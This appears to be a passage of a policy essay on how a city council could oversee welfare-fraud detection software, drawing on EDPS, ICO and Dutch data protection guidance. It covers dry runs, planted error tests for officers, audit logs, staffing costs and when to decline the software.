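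| Daily use | Benefits officer | The file, the reason for the flag, and how often flags are wrong | Any flag, or further running | Her first opinion, her reasons, her time and her powers |
| Complaints | Official new to the case | The claimant's account and the data behind the flag | The original decision | Outcome, cause, and date payments resumed |
| Change | Director, with an analyst | What changed, and its effect on test results | The update | Version number and repeated tests |
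| Retirement | City council | Whether the software still beats the alternatives | Renewal | Expiry date, vote, and proof of deletion |

### Purpose, target and data

The council should compare the software with the best simpler check, because almost anything looks useful compared with no check at all. The UK Government's AI Playbook (2025) asks officials to accept that an established technology sometimes solves a problem more easily than AI. Suppose the city could match declared incomes against payroll records, and this would find 500 of the cheats and wrongly flag 300 people. The software would flag all 800 of these people too, and would add 300 cheats and 4,650 honest claimants. Its overall ratio of about six honest claimants to each cheat doesn't show that it adds more than 15 for each extra cheat it finds.

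Next, the head of benefits has to define what the software predicts. Past fraud findings exist only for people the office investigated, so software trained to predict them would partly learn whom investigators used to suspect. Overpayments are easier to count, but many come from honest mistakes by claimants or from the office's own errors. A usable target might be an overpayment above €500 that the claimant knew about and that was upheld in any appeal. The council should at least consider also using the same records to train software to find people who receive too little.

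On data, the Dutch data protection authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens (2024), advised that public bodies may, without a specific law, use software to select people for checks, provided they investigate and deal with the risk of discrimination beforehand, reassess it periodically, and have a person meaningfully involved in deciding what happens to those selected. These conditions matter because Dutch tax officials wrongly accused tens of thousands of parents of childcare benefit fraud. Even so, the authority later had to ask the tax administration urgently for a plan, due by 1 December 2025, to test its selection tools.

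In its response, the tax administration, the Belastingdienst, listed the authority's three concerns: the administration might not be able to show that its selection criteria were objective and lawful, it had no regular check for discrimination, and human involvement after a selection was not always meaningful, or the administration could not yet show that it was. The city could avoid the first problem by writing down why it needs each data field and which groups that field might single out. Leaving out nationality won't help much if postcodes reveal it.

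### A dry run before launch

For three months, the software could flag claims without the flags having any effect. Officers would investigate the flagged claims mixed with random ones, without knowing which were which. Without the random claims, the city would learn nothing about the people the software does not flag. The city would need thousands of random claims to estimate how much fraud the software misses, because only about one unflagged claim in 500 would be fraudulent. The drawback is that an official will go through the affairs of the people chosen, nearly all of whom will be honest.

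The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) oversees how EU institutions handle personal data. Its *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026) states that an organisation should not put a system into use if it needs frequent human intervention to avoid harm. About 86 per cent of the flags from the city's software are wrong, so this rule seems to exclude it altogether.

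Whether the software breaks this rule depends on what a flag triggers. If a flag suspends payments, officers must reverse 4,950 of 5,750 suspensions to prevent harm, and the city should not launch the software. If a flag only sends a file to an officer for review, a wrong flag takes an hour of the officer's time and intrudes somewhat on the claimant's privacy, but the claimant can still pay the rent. The director should therefore approve the consequences of a flag as well as the software. The director should also set the pass marks before seeing any results, because after a year of spending almost any result can look acceptable.

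### What the officer needs

To overrule the system, the officer needs power, information and freedom. The EDPS's *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) adds "fitting intentions", a condition from work by Sterz and colleagues. Here it means that she is trying to protect claimants from harm, not just to close files. The EDPS checklist also includes a maximum workload per shift, no other duties during reviews, and rest periods after distressing decisions.

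An officer who sees only what the software saw can do little more than repeat its work. The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' *Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025), a consultation draft, gives two examples of what she might notice. A misplaced comma can turn an ordinary sum into a suspicious one, and an address field may be empty because the claimant has a protected address. She could clear up either quickly if she can see the original form or phone the claimant. But being asked for more information can itself distress people, so her training should cover when to ask. (The final version followed on 23 July 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Dutch Data Protection Authority released whitepaper on meaningful human intervention*.)

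Small choices on the screen matter too. The Dutch authority warns that a red score suggests guilt, and that sorting people alphabetically by town could lead to more checks on people in Amsterdam than in Zoetermeer. It also suggests adding the files of random, unselected people to the officer's pile, so that she can't treat a file's presence there as evidence.

The software should also hand over cases that it cannot assess to a person. The EDPS gives the example of welfare claims with conflicting income records or undocumented hardship, but warns that a system will not reliably hand these over unless its designers built in a way to do so.

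The officer will still miss patterns that appear only across many claims. Gaube and colleagues, in a framework from a 2025 seminar at Schloss Dagstuhl in Germany, therefore describe three layers of oversight. In the city, the officer would correct single flags as they arrive. An analyst would watch for patterns over weeks and could have the model retrained, and a compliance officer would enforce the law and the supplier's contract. People in each layer monitor the system, assess the risk, decide and intervene, and they can pass a problem to another layer. If the officer clears five people in a week because of joint bank accounts, the analyst can check whether her colleagues have cleared many more for the same reason.

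Gaube and colleagues turned the framework into a template and tried it on hiring, air traffic control, insulin delivery and medical diagnosis. In the hiring case, they found a risk that two appointed overseers would each leave the oversight to the other. The city should therefore name one person for each power, including the power to stop the system.

### Where the guidance conflicts

The sources differ most on whether someone must look at every case. The ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?*, draft guidance updated in March 2026, asks reviewers to apply its criteria to every decision. Spot checks are not enough, because the decisions that nobody checked had no human involvement. Designing the system doesn't count as human involvement either, since it happens long before any decision about a particular person.

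The EDPS accepts that an office handling many decisions may review only a sample, but warns that harm may come before the review and that errors in unreviewed cases may go unnoticed. Where live review is impossible, as with chatbots, the UK Government asks for human control at other stages. Gaube and colleagues count developers who monitor a system as overseers.

These positions conflict less than they appear to, because the ICO is defining when the law treats a decision as solely automated, while the others are mainly asking how to reduce harm. A city that reviews one suspension in ten may have a decent safety check, but the other nine are still solely automated decisions, and the city can't use the sample to deny those nine claimants their legal safeguards.

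The Dutch authority and the EDPS also disagree about the flag itself. The Dutch authority allows software to select people if a person is meaningfully involved before anything happens to them. The EDPS would presume that a process is automated wherever staff rely heavily on a system's recommendations. The EDPS's presumption is safer, because meaningful involvement is easy to claim. The Dutch tax administration could not always demonstrate it, and the ICO (2026) reports evidence that organisations implement it inconsistently.

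The EDPS wants the software to display a confidence score, while the Dutch authority warns that a bare number means little and that whatever an officer sees first can anchor her judgement. The city could satisfy both by having her record her own opinion first, then showing her the score and how often claims with that score turned out to be fraudulent. An explanation alone could make her decisions worse. The EDPS cites an experiment in which 220 clinicians chose antidepressants less accurately when a wrong recommendation came with an easily understood explanation.

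### Planting known errors

Airports test baggage screeners by adding fake threats to X-ray images at unpredictable moments and telling the screener immediately whether she caught them. The EDPS recommends similar tests for people who oversee automated decisions. The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens calls its version mystery shopping, in which an organisation feeds reviewers misleading data or outputs and checks whether they object.

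The city would use invented claimants, so that no real person could lose money. It would plant 200 wrong flags, each with an innocent explanation somewhere in the file, such as a large deposit that a funeral bill accounts for. Suppose officers clear 80 of them. Their catch rate is 40 per cent, with a margin of error of

1.96 × √(0.4 × 0.6 / 200) ≈ 0.07

or about 7 percentage points, so the true rate probably lies between 33 and 47 per cent. Halving the margin would take four times as many files.

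The city should also plant 200 correct flags, because officers who cleared everyone would get a perfect score on the wrong flags. If officers clear 10 of the correct flags, their rate of wrongful overrides is 5 per cent, give or take 3 percentage points.

Over a year, such officers would clear 1,980 of the 4,950 honest claimants and 40 of the 800 cheats. The city would then act against 3,730 people, of whom 2,970, or about four in five, had done nothing wrong. Even if officers cleared 47 per cent of the honest claimants, the city would still act against about 2,600 of them.

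If the council decided that at most one in twenty of the people it penalises may be innocent, officers would have to clear all but 40 of the honest claimants, a catch rate above 99 per cent. Two hundred planted files could not confirm such a rate, because officers who missed none of them might still miss up to 1.5 per cent of honest claimants in the long run. The city therefore can't rely on officers reading files and has to ask claimants for an explanation before it acts.

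Invented files may be easier to judge than real ones, so the city should base them on old cases with known outcomes. If ten officers each see 20 of the wrong flags, an officer who clears 8 scores 40%, with a margin of error of about 21 percentage points, which is far too wide for ranking staff. The EDPS wants management to receive regular figures on errors caught and flags overridden, but the Dutch authority warns that monitoring can discourage reviewers from challenging the software. The city could report totals for the whole office and give individual results only to the officer concerned.

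Time per case is easier to measure. The Dutch authority sets no minimum because the right amount of time depends on the decision, but the dry run would show how long officers need for the city's own files. If they needed an hour per case then and now take six minutes, they have probably stopped working through the bank records.

The stop function needs to be tested in a drill. The analyst could simulate an overnight doubling of flags in one district and see whether an officer halts the system, which the EDPS says she should be able to do without fear of reprisal. The analyst would time how long she took to act and how long the software took to stop, then check that queued letters were not sent and that benefits were still being paid. At least one drill should stop the live system, because a test copy has no queue of real letters.

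### What a log has to show

Suppose a claimant's payments stop and a court asks whether anyone could have prevented it. According to the log, the software flagged the claim at 10.14, officer 27 opened and confirmed it at 10.15, and payments stopped at 10.16. Janssen (2026) argues in *From Runtime Records to Legal Findings* that the court can't answer its question from a log like this, even if nobody has tampered with it, because the log shows what happened but not whether the officer had the power and the time to prevent it.

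Janssen's criterion requires the record to link each event to a legal category, so that "payments stopped" counts as a decision with legal effect. The record must also show the relation between events that the answer depends on. To show that a person could have intervened, it must show that she had the authority to do so at that moment and enough time to act. The city's log would need to show that officer 27 still had permission to reject this kind of flag, that a rejection would have kept the payments going, and how long she had. She had at most two minutes, so a fuller log would help the claimant rather than the city.

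Janssen presents these features as necessary but not sufficient. A complete record can be false, or can describe an officer who had an hour but didn't read the file. A record of one claim also can't establish discrimination, which is a pattern across many claims. Janssen plans to give three groups of experts different records of the same cases, but has no results yet. One group will get bare logs, another will get logs that also trace how events are connected, and the third will get fully labelled records. If the experts with bare logs did just as well as those with labelled records, Janssen would accept that the criterion is false or trivial. The criterion is close to a point of logic, so the experiment will mainly show whether experts can infer the missing information from context.

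The ICO separately asks organisations to record how a person took part in each decision. The city could meet both demands with one entry per claim, covering the officer's first opinion, the documents she opened, her reasons, her permissions and the time she had. Neither she nor the supplier should be able to edit the entry afterwards.

### Complaints, updates and an expiry date

A claimant who is told about the flag can complain, and the official who hears her should have the power to restart her payments that day. Neither a good appeal nor a good review makes up for the absence of the other, because the ICO requires human involvement before the organisation applies the decision, and Crick treats contestability as a separate test of human involvement, alongside controllability and authority. The analyst should sort complaints by cause, since ten complaints about joint accounts probably point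 to a fault that correcting each case won't repair.

When the supplier updates the software, the officers' training may no longer fit it, so the EDPS wants organisations to reassess their oversight each time. The city should repeat the planted tests before accepting a new version, and its contract should let it go back to the old one. It may also need to retest when the software hasn't changed. For example, a new government allowance could give thousands of honest claimants income that the software isn't set up to account for.

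The council could approve the software for only two years, after which it would switch off unless the council voted to renew it. In Baum and Laux's terms, this makes the council a gate. The council can refuse renewal in practice only if staff can still find fraud without the software, which is a good reason to follow the EDPS's advice and regularly test officers without it. The UK Government tells public bodies to know how to close a system down securely. The city would delete the risk scores so that old flags don't affect anyone later, but keep the logs needed for pending appeals.

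### Staff costs and the five views

Most of the cost is staff time, illustrated here with invented figures. At an hour each, the 5,750 flagged files take 5,750 hours. The EDPS recommends that a second officer independently check decisions with legal effects, which might take another 1,000 hours. Reading 400 planted files and 500 random ones takes 900 hours, and complaints perhaps 800. The total is 8,450 hours a year, or five to six full-time officers. With an analyst and a compliance officer, and at €70,000 a person, the city would pay about €530,000 a year, or more than €650 for each cheat even if officers confirmed all 800. Some of this work would be necessary under any fraud check. If officers spent five minutes on each flagged file instead of an hour, those files would take about 480 hours instead of 5,750, and a supplier's promised savings may consist largely of that difference.

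Supporters of the five views would spend any extra money at different stages. Those who want a person to make the decision would hire more officers to work with the system day to day, and might hide the score from them. Those who mainly want the power to override and stop the system would pay for better screens, planted errors and drills. Those who rely more on institutions would strengthen the council's first decision, the launch, the checks on updates and the renewal vote.

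Those who put the affected people first would spend on notice and complaints, and perhaps on a panel of claimants with a say in the target and the data. Those who would let machines overrule human judgement when the machines are better would invest in the target and the testing. They would compare the software's results with and without reviewers, and restrict overrides that made the results worse. If the city could afford only one of these improvements, it should probably choose a longer dry run, because the results would help it judge how many officers it needs, whether their overrides help and whether the project should continue.

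### When to leave the software off

Some systems should never reach a dry run. The EDPS wants authorities to prohibit systems that violate fundamental rights rather than add a human reviewer to them, and it would reject emotion recognition in recruitment outright. The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens warns that detailed questions about human intervention can distract an organisation from the possibility that the decision itself is unethical.

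Fraud checks on welfare claims can be legitimate, so whether the city should use the software depends on what its tests find. The city should decide after the dry run and before the launch, when it knows how often the flags are wrong and how many of those errors its officers catch, but no claimant has lost any money. It should not use the software if a wrong flag could stop an honest person's payments before someone with time and authority has heard her explanation, or if it can't pay for enough people to hear these explanations. It should also stop using the software if officers later leave and nobody replaces them.

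The council in the example could choose the payroll match instead. Officers would read 800 files rather than 5,750, and 4,650 honest claimants would avoid a check. But the city would miss 300 cheats whom the software would have flagged, and the council would have to defend that choice to voters.
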